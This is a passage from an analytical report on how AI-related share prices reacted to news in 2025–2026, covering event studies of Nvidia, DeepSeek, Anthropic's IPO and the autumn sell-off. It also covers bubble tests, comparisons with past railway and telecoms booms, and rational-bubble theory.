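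Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares rose 31.5% that day, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). Business Today's *'I am honoured to return to NVIDIA'* reports that they had closed at $125.53 the previous Friday, so the gain was almost $40 a share. The largest fall reported on the day of the resignation was $25. Investors may have grown more worried about the company between the two dates, but in that time Nvidia also published its quarterly results and the whole market fell. The reinstatement may also have come with other good news, such as President Trump's support for Huang.

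Business Today also reports that CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds in which Nvidia has invested, rose more than 25% before the market opened. Their investors probably cared whether Nvidia would keep financing the two companies. Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value that day without any news about what AI can do.

### Other news and leaks

Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) lists three other pieces of news: a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its accounts, a Senate hearing the day before about the suspected diversion of its chips, and an unexpected fall in US employment.

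Comparing companies and the timing of their falls helps to separate these causes. Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026) reports that Broadcom fell 7.9% and AMD 8%. If Nvidia's late accounts had been the main cause, Nvidia should have fallen further than its rivals. The US employment figures are also unlikely to be the main cause, because shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo, where trading ended hours before the figures were published. The OpenAI report was therefore probably the main cause, although the Senate hearing could also have hurt every chipmaker by making stricter export controls more likely.

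Leaks are harder to deal with because they move the price before the official date. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies 29 model releases by five leading developers. It ranks companies by how closely their share prices had moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. In the five days after a release, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 1.7% more on average than shares in the least exposed fifth, or 0.9% more after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The second figure is only weakly significant.

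The gap began to open before the releases, and reached about 3.5% when measured from five days beforehand. Investors may have heard about the models early, or labs may tend to release them when such shares are already rising. Starting the window earlier captures the effect of any leak but doesn't show which explanation is right. The result is still a useful contrast with long-term bond yields, which fell around model releases.

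A subtler mistake is to find a large fall first and look for its cause afterwards. About 12 of the 250 trading days in a year will pass a 5% significance test by chance, and there is AI news on all of them. In a fair test, researchers choose the events before looking at the prices.

### DeepSeek: cheaper AI and chipmakers

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Its reported training costs were also very low. If labs could build and run such models with far fewer chips, chipmakers' expected sales were too high.

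Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January, a week after the release. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $590 billion and reports that DeepSeek's app had by then overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US rankings. An event study that covered only the release date and the following day would have missed the fall.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the R1 episode with the release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot, another Chinese lab.

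| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Index of chip shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | Not listed | −17.1% |

Nvidia's abnormal return, meaning its return minus the S&P 500's, was −15.5% in January 2025. Meta, a large buyer of chips, rose. Like DeepSeek's model, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the best models, but Moonshot charged much more, so investors had less reason to expect lower demand for chips. Shares fell most at rival Chinese labs that sold similar models and had few other businesses.

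Taboga does not treat these figures as effects of the two models. The windows are based on market commentators' accounts of when prices reacted, so they were likely to include large moves. Companies were also publishing quarterly results during both windows. In July 2026, the US–Iran war was escalating again, and investors were already reassessing chip shares more generally.

An event study shows how investors' beliefs changed, but not whether those beliefs were right. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, so the drop in demand for chips that investors feared had not happened by then. This doesn't prove that the fall in January was a mistake, because a share price also reflects what investors expect after 2026.

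### Citrini: AI that works too well

In late February 2026 a report by the research firm Citrini Research described nearly the opposite danger. In its scenario, AI improves so fast that many highly paid office workers lose their jobs and default on their mortgages, and share prices collapse. Millions of people saw the report, and on 23 February it contributed to a fall in the S&P 500. Companies whose business AI might replace, such as IBM and the software firm Datadog, fell, while the supermarket chain Kroger and the household-goods maker Clorox rose.

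The pattern across companies fits the scenario, but the report's effect is hard to measure with an event study. The report contained a story rather than a new measurement of AI, so investors must have been reacting to an argument or to one another. Tariffs and Anthropic were also in the news that day.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how easily such events overlap. It examines Anthropic-related news, including an event on 24 February. One of its main windows runs from the day before to the day after, which includes the Citrini sell-off. Around this date, trading was about twice its normal volume among companies that service old computer systems, whose business Anthropic's products might threaten. But it was also about twice normal among the software and infrastructure companies that the study used as a comparison, so the extra trading can't be due only to Anthropic's effect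 on old computer systems.

Share prices can fall on AI news even when investors have not lost faith in AI. Chipmakers' shares fell in January 2025 because investors thought AI might need less equipment, and software firms' shares fell in February 2026 because investors thought they might lose customers to AI.

### AI shares in 2026

Chip shares rallied until June, when SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, listed on the stock market. It raised $75 billion at first, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the total reached about $86 billion once its banks had sold extra shares. After a solid first day, its shares fell by close to 50% over the following month, according to an opinion column in NDTV Profit (2026). Investors were therefore turning away from one of the year's most prominent AI listings well before the autumn.

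Nvidia's value peaked at about $5.78 trillion in early October. On 8 October, AI shares fell on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). By the eve of Huang's resignation, Nvidia had lost about a quarter of its value.

The figures below for 19 November come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and those for 1 December from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The other figures come from sources already named.

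| Date in 2026 | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Chip shares −5.8%, S&P 500 −1.5% |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | Nvidia between −5% and −14% during the day |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq exchange | Nasdaq Composite −2.3%, S&P 500 −2.0% |
| 23 November | Huang returns | Nvidia +31.5% |
| 1 December | AI shares continue to recover | Nasdaq Composite +1.3%, Nvidia +2.7%, AMD +8.4% |
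| 4 December | OpenAI misses its revenue target | Nasdaq Composite −2.4%, S&P 500 −1.5%, Nvidia −7.8%, CoreWeave −12.2% |

Companies listed on Nasdaq lost $1.3 trillion of value in November, according to The Week. By 30 November, Nvidia was 38% below its peak, and Oracle and CoreWeave were both about 70% below theirs. Shares rebounded briefly in early December, but after a fall on 4 December the S&P 500 ended the week almost exactly where it had started.

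Anthropic went public during the worst of the sell-off. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and another $26 billion in a private sale. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Investors who received shares in the offering gained 17%, while those who bought at the opening price lost 13%.

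Neither figure measures news about AI well. Companies usually sell new shares below what the market will pay, and investors had ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were available. Subtracting the Nasdaq's return gives an abnormal gain of about 19% over the offer price, but much of that probably reflects a low offer price rather than a change in expectations. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main US indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, so strong demand for one lab's shares did not restore confidence in the rest of the industry.

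### Why AI shares fell in the autumn

Some investors may have come to expect slower AI progress, but the models were improving. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 9 November, in the middle of the sell-off, and METR had just estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Share prices respond to surprises, so even a record can disappoint investors who expected more. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, for example, had a muted reception even though it roughly matched Fable 5.2 on the index, so its reception looks more like a sales problem than a technical one.

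Doubts about who will profit explain more of the evidence. The falls of 8 October and 4 December both followed reports about OpenAI's revenue. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* quotes Kyle Rodda of the trading company Capital.com, who attributes the whole sell-off to fears that AI companies will earn less than investors had hoped and that investment will fall as a result. It also reports that the labs have cut some prices and that MiniMax's shares jumped by almost 50% in early December after the company released a well-reviewed model. Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%* reports that on 4 December Anthropic was up 1.1%, after briefly reaching its highest price since listing, while chipmakers were falling by 8% or more. Investors who had lost faith in AI progress should have sold Anthropic too, unless they thought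 it would gain most of the customers OpenAI was losing.

Financing costs probably made the falls worse, but interest rates alone do not explain the daily moves. AI shares rose on 1 December as government bond yields jumped, and fell on 4 December as yields eased. Small companies also did well, even though they often depend heavily on borrowing. The Russell 2000 index of smaller companies gained 11.7% for the year, compared with 4.1% for the Nasdaq Composite, according to La Nación.

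The supply of money for AI companies may matter more than the general level of interest rates. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to $20 billion, and that the Australian data-centre company Firmus pulled back from a planned listing. Shares in the most indebted companies fell furthest. The listed neoclouds together owe about $100 billion, nine times their annual revenue. But debt magnifies shareholders' losses from any bad news, so CoreWeave's 70% fall could have come from more expensive credit, weaker expected demand or both.

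Politics clearly mattered for Nvidia, which faced Huang's resignation, an investigation and hostile questions from Congress. But it explains the start of the sell-off less well, because Nvidia's shares had already fallen a long way before the first reports about Huang. Head Topics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO* mentions two broader political risks: growing public hostility to AI and a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027.

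Calls to slow development fit the timing least well. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), about three weeks before Nvidia's shares peaked. If investors had expected the essay to lead quickly to limits on AI, chip shares should have fallen the next Monday. Its effect could still have built up gradually as new laws came to seem more likely, but MacKinlay warns that event studies are bad at detecting this kind of change.

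The best single explanation is that investors lowered their estimates of AI suppliers' revenue, and that debt and Nvidia's troubles then deepened the losses. These causes are hard to separate because lower expected revenue also makes lenders more cautious.

### What a fall says about AI progress

A chipmaker's shares can fall sharply while AI progress continues at the same pace or even speeds up. Suppose Nvidia sells a processor for $100 that costs $25 to make. If competition forced it to cut the price to $71.50 and it sold the same number, its gross profit would fall by 38%, as much as its shares had fallen by the end of November. AI companies could then buy the same computing power for 28.5% less.

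A fall is still some evidence that investors expect slower progress. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of a slowdown, and thinks a sell-off like this one has a 60% chance of happening if a slowdown is coming and a 40% chance otherwise. After the sell-off, the reader's estimate should rise to 27% (0.12/0.44). If a new capability record is half as likely when a slowdown is coming as when it isn't, then also seeing a record should lower the estimate to 16%, below the original 20%.

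Comparing share prices across different kinds of company gives a stronger test. If investors expected AI to stall, shares in labs and chipmakers should both fall, and shares in the software and services firms that Citrini's scenario hurt should rise because those firms would face less competition from AI. If investors expected AI to become cheaper, shares in chipmakers should fall while shares in firms that buy computing power do better.

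## Applying bubble tests and historical comparisons

Economists have looked for signs that distinguish bubbles from other booms, because a fall in share prices does not show that the earlier prices were too high. Some count how often steep price rises have ended in crashes. Others test whether a price is growing explosively, or weigh prices alongside evidence on profits, debt and hype. All these methods can raise false alarms, because shares also rise steeply when a company's prospects improve.

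### How often steep rises end in crashes

*Bubbles for Fama* defines a run-up as a period when an industry's shares gain at least 100% in two years, beat the market by at least 100 percentage points over those years, and gain at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition excludes industries that are only recovering from a slump. The paper defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a high point at some time in the next two years. The table shows what happened after rises of different sizes in the shares of US industries.

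| Two-year rise | Episodes | Share that crashed | Average return over the next two years, minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | – | 14% | +4% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

After a rise of 100%, a crash was nearly four times as likely as usual. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over two years, but the other 19 gained 46%, so the average return across all 40 was almost exactly zero.

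Half the alarms were therefore false. Healthcare met the definition in April 1978, and its shares gained another 70% in the next two years. The industries that did crash rose another 30% on average before peaking, about six months after the alarm. The test can also miss a slow decline. An industry that loses 20% a year is down 36% after two years, which does not count as a crash.

The crash rates are less certain than they look. Even if the 15 largest run-ups were independent, the 12 crashes among them would be consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. They are not independent, since the technology boom of the late 1990s alone accounts for four of the 40 run-ups of 100%. Data from outside the US give some support for a link between large run-ups and crashes. Half of the 107 run-ups of 100% there ended in crashes, compared with a usual rate of 24%.

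In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) repeated the test on data from 1871 to 1938 and extended the original test to 2024. Average returns after a run-up were again flat, but both crashes and further booms became more likely after an industry had doubled in a single year. They conclude that a boom mainly identifies volatile industries. *Bubbles for Fama* found no such increase in further booms, and the higher crash rate it found remained after allowing for past volatility. The disagreement matters to investors because some would accept a higher risk of a crash for a higher chance of a large gain, but the added risk without that chance makes an investment worse.

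Other features also preceded crashes, including rising volatility, accelerating prices, larger gains at newer firms and many firms issuing shares. Sales growth in US industries did not help predict which run-ups would crash. The measure of share issuance counts firms that listed or increased their number of shares by at least 5% in the past year, not the money they raised. In March 1999, 48% of software firms met that definition. SpaceX and Anthropic would count as only two firms, despite raising enormous sums in 2026.

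Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm, applied the definition of a run-up to recent prices. The Barron's article *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* reports that US technology shares as a whole did not meet it, because their two-year lead over the S&P 500 peaked at 69 percentage points, but semiconductor shares did. The semiconductor result is the better match because the original study used fairly narrow industries, including chips. Based on the historical record, chip shares then had roughly an even chance of crashing within two years. By mid-November 2026 they had lost about a quarter of their value, still well short of the 40% loss that counts as a crash.

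### Why single shares need a different test

The same firm also tested individual companies. On 30 October 2025, 29 companies in the S&P 500 met the definition, compared with 46 at the peak in 2000, according to Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition*. Ned Davis Research considered 18 of the 29 to be AI-related. These counts help compare how widespread the two booms were, but they don't mean each of the 29 companies had a 53% chance of crashing.

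A single share moves much more than an industry, because good luck at one firm tends to offset bad luck at another. In *Bubbles for Fama*, the average run-up was 5.5 times the typical variation in the industry's returns over two years. For a share twice as volatile as its industry, the same rise would be only 2.75 times the typical variation, so it is a much weaker sign that something unusual is happening. A company can also double in value by taking customers from a rival, without investors becoming more optimistic about the industry.

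Falls of 40% are also much more common among individual shares than among whole industries, so a high crash rate after a run-up may not be much higher than usual. Suppose that 40% of volatile shares fall this far in any two-year period, compared with 55% of those that have just doubled. Doubling would then raise the risk by only 15 percentage points, whereas for industries it raised the risk by 39 points, from 14% to 53%.

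### Prices that grow explosively

Date-stamping tests estimate when a bubble began and ended from the way a price grows. They compare the price with a random walk, in which each day's price is the previous day's plus an unpredictable change. In simplified form, the researcher estimates:

price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + random change

If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, with μ as its average daily gain. If δ is above 1, the expected gain grows as the price rises. For example, if δ is 1.002 and μ is zero, investors can expect a $100 share to gain 20 cents in a day and a $200 share to gain 40 cents. The researcher repeats the estimate with each new day's price. A bubble starts when the estimated δ is further above 1 than chance would normally explain, and ends when the evidence of explosive growth weakens.

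The standard version of this test assumes constant volatility, so it can mistake a turbulent period for a bubble. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) developed a version that lets volatility change over time. They applied it to daily prices for Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir. To filter out brief jumps, they dated a bubble's start only when the signal lasted at least two months.

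For 2022 to 2026, the older test found explosive prices at 11 of the 12 companies, while the new one found them at six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. Bubbles that began in September or October 2025 were still under way at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron when the data ended in spring 2026. The Nasdaq index showed no bubble between 2020 and 2026, although the same test found one from April 1995 to September 2000.

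These results are weaker evidence than the word "bubble" suggests. Only Micron's 95% confidence interval for δ lies entirely above 1, so an ordinary random walk could explain most of the other companies' prices. Since 10% of random walks pass the test's threshold, at least one of 12 independent random walks would pass 72% of the time. Sarkar and Wells also chose companies that were among the largest by March 2026, and companies often become that large because their shares have risen steeply. They give two sets of dates for Nvidia's bubble, January to August 2024 and November 2023 to September 2024.

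Justified optimism can also trigger the test. In the recommended version, the signal is n × (δ − 1), where n is the number of trading days, and the threshold is one tenth of the natural logarithm of n. After 1,000 days, or about four years, the threshold is 0.69, so δ must be above about 1.0007. Suppose a company's profits grow smoothly by 30% a year and its shares always cost 20 times its profits. Then δ is 1.00104 and the signal is 1.04, so the test finds a bubble even though the shares have not become more expensive relative to profits. Random noise tends to lower the estimate of δ, so a real share price would have to grow faster than this to exceed the threshold, but justified growth could still trigger the test.

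One solution is to test the ratio of price to sales or profits instead of the price. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by 85% in the year to April 2026. If its share price had risen by the same percentage, its price-to-sales ratio would not have changed. But this test can miss a bubble if the boom has temporarily inflated profits too.

Even a correct result may not help an investor decide when to buy or sell. The test dates the start of the Nasdaq bubble almost five years before prices peaked in March 2000, and its end about six months after the peak.

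### Weighing mixed evidence

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) argue that no single test can settle whether AI is a bubble. They propose judging each part of the industry separately on five kinds of evidence: how much of its business depends on AI, its value based on future profits, how its share price behaves, the level of hype and new share issues, and whether its capital spending can pay for itself. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in privately owned AI labs, unprofitable application companies and speculative data-centre projects, and the least in profitable suppliers of chips and computing.

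This is plausible, but the paper presents no new estimates. Its first hypothesis for future research, that bubbles are concentrated in these riskier parts of the industry, is close to its own conclusion. Wang and Chen describe a statistical model that could use past data to weight each measure, but they do not estimate it. Instead, they list the evidence on each side and judge the balance. For nearly every item, they give one interpretation that suggests a bubble and another that does not. Heavy capital spending, for instance, may be wasteful or a necessary early stage of a new technology. A reader therefore can't tell what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

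Adding up several warning signs can also exaggerate the danger, because many of them respond to the same price rise. Suppose a reader puts the chance that chip shares are in a bubble at 20%, and a steep price rise doubles the odds, which raises the estimate to 33%. If a test for explosive growth and a measure of hype each doubled the odds again, the estimate would reach 67%. But if both only reflect that same price rise, it should stay close to 33%.

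The two papers seem to disagree about chipmakers. Sarkar and Wells find some of their clearest bubbles there, whereas Wang and Chen consider the leading chip companies relatively well supported by profits. They differ partly because their methods can observe different things. Date-stamping needs a daily market price, so it cannot test private labs and startups. Fast-growing profits, the main reason Wang and Chen are less worried about chipmakers, can also cause date-stamping to detect a bubble where there is none.

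### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Comparing the AI boom with past investment booms provides a check that does not rely on share prices alone. The table uses Van Nieuwerburgh's US estimates, with the AI figure taken from the September version of the paper. Each total is the yearly average multiplied by the number of years.

| Boom | Average investment a year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP | Main assets left behind |
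|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% of GDP | 62% | Track, bridges and land |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% | Power stations and lines |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 6% | Fibre-optic cable |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | 29% | Buildings, power connections and chips |

Relative to the economy, AI investment would be larger each year than investment in any of the earlier booms, but its total over the whole period would be less than half that of railway investment. The AI figure is also a projection, and companies may cancel much of the work, while the figures for the earlier booms are for money that companies spent.

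British railways had a shorter and sharper boom in the 1840s. Sarkar and Wells describe a steep rise followed by a severe reversal, as investors expected higher returns than railways could deliver. Trains kept running after the crash, which shows that a technology can succeed even when many of its investors lose money.

Borrowing contributed to the trouble in both American railways and 1990s telecoms. The largest AI investors are in a stronger position because they have profitable older businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that about 60% of the money for AI infrastructure will be equity and 40% debt. But hyperscalers use much of their equity to buy computing equipment, so debt probably pays for 70% to 80% of the buildings and power infrastructure. The owners of those facilities could therefore get into trouble as indebted railways did, even if Alphabet and Microsoft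 did not.

**Valuations.** The US market as a whole was almost as expensive in August 2026 as at the end of the 1990s. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, at 41, compared with 44 in December 1999 and a long-run average of about 17. The ratio is higher when earnings have grown quickly. A share that costs 20 times its latest yearly earnings has a Shiller ratio of about 25 if those earnings have grown by 5% a year, and about 35 if they have grown by 15%. Charles Schwab's *What Is a Market Bubble?* uses latest yearly earnings instead, and even by this measure the S&P 500 was expensive at its March 2000 peak, at 28.3 times earnings compared with a 20-year average of 17.

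Nvidia's shares trade at less than ten times forecast earnings, which makes them very different from shares in an internet company with no profits. Earnings expectations for the whole market resemble those of 1999 more closely. Expected long-term earnings growth was 20.2% in June 2026, above its 2000 peak of 18.6% (Fortune, 2026).

**Demand.** In the telecoms boom, companies built far more capacity than their customers used. Only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use in 2002. By contrast, AI companies have been short of computing power in 2026, and labs have paid high prices to get it at short notice. This is evidence that existing data centres are not idle, but it is much weaker evidence of demand for those that will open in 2029 or 2030.

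### What remains after a bust

Owners of unused fibre could wait for demand to catch up. If 2.7% of the network was in use and traffic doubled every year, the network would fill in a little over five years. By then, chips with a five-year life would be obsolete. How long chips last is disputed, but nobody expects them to last as long as railway track or fibre.

Even a much smaller surplus would be costly. If a company had twice the data-centre capacity it needed and demand grew by 30% a year, it would take about 2.6 years to fill the data centres. That is more than half the useful life of a chip that lasts five years, compared with about a tenth for a cable that lasts 25.

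About two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment. Counting only the long-lived buildings and power infrastructure would therefore reduce the AI figure in the table to about 1.2% of GDP a year, close to the figure for electrification and half the figure for railways. The railway figure also includes some equipment that wore out, such as locomotives, so this comparison slightly exaggerates the difference between railways and AI.

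Chips' short lives would be an advantage in a bust, because most of the excess computing power would disappear within a few years if companies stopped replacing them, whereas unused fibre could hold prices down for much longer. Future AI companies would inherit fewer useful assets, but they might not have to compete for as long with suppliers selling off old capacity.

Useful assets don't guarantee profits for the companies that built them. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how electricity let manufacturers reorganise their factories and become much more productive. The electricity companies captured little of this gain because they had to sell power at regulated prices. AI companies mostly set their own prices, but competition could similarly limit how much they gain from their customers' higher productivity.

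### Can a boom and bust be rational?

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2009 that a new technology can produce what looks like a bubble even if investors behave sensibly. At first, nobody knows how productive the technology will be. Good news raises the share prices of the companies that develop it. While these companies are a small part of the economy, investors can spread the risk by owning other shares. But as the whole economy comes to depend on the technology, its failure would hurt nearly everything investors own, so they demand a higher return for the risk. Share prices can then fall even if the technology is succeeding.

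The price formula from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose investors require a 9% return and think a company's payouts will grow by either 2% or 6% a year, with equal chances. Its shares are worth 23.8 times next year's payout. If good news raises the chance of 6% growth to 80%, the shares rise to 29.5 times the payout. If the technology then spreads and investors start to require 11%, the shares fall 38%, to 18.2 times the payout, although investors are more confident about the technology than they were at the start.

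On this account, people see the bubble only in hindsight. Historians study railways and the internet because these technologies spread, and forget the ones that never became important enough to create economy-wide risk. AI has both great uncertainty and fast adoption, which, as Goetzmann and colleagues note, make a technology most prone to such bubbles in the model.

Economists who see booms as ordinary speculation point out that crashes are partly predictable. *Bubbles for Fama* accepts that its crash rates alone do not prove irrationality, since sensible investors may buy until they receive bad news. But if investors demanded more for greater risk, they should on average earn higher returns afterwards. Instead, US industries returned 10 percentage points less than safe government debt over the two years after a 100% run-up, and 30 points less after a 125% run-up. With so few episodes, neither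 figure is conclusive. The paper also finds that share issues and accelerating prices help to predict low returns, which is stronger evidence because investors could have seen those signs at the time.

Analysts have tended to overestimate earnings growth since at least 1985, which is also evidence of speculation. People who learn sensibly from experience should not make the same mistake for 40 years. Lamont, quoted by Fortune, sees the latest forecasts as "yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999".

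Both explanations could be partly right about AI. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in data-centre property companies now move as closely with the non-AI part of the US market as with AI shares. Pástor and Veronesi's theory predicts this as AI becomes a risk to the whole economy, but it could also happen if the same optimistic investors were buying everything. Profits over the next few years should help tell the two explanations apart. If AI companies earn about what investors expected in early October 2026 and their shares stay cheaper, the better explanation is that investors demanded a higher return for taking risk. If profits fall far short, as they did at many internet companies, investors were probably too optimistic.
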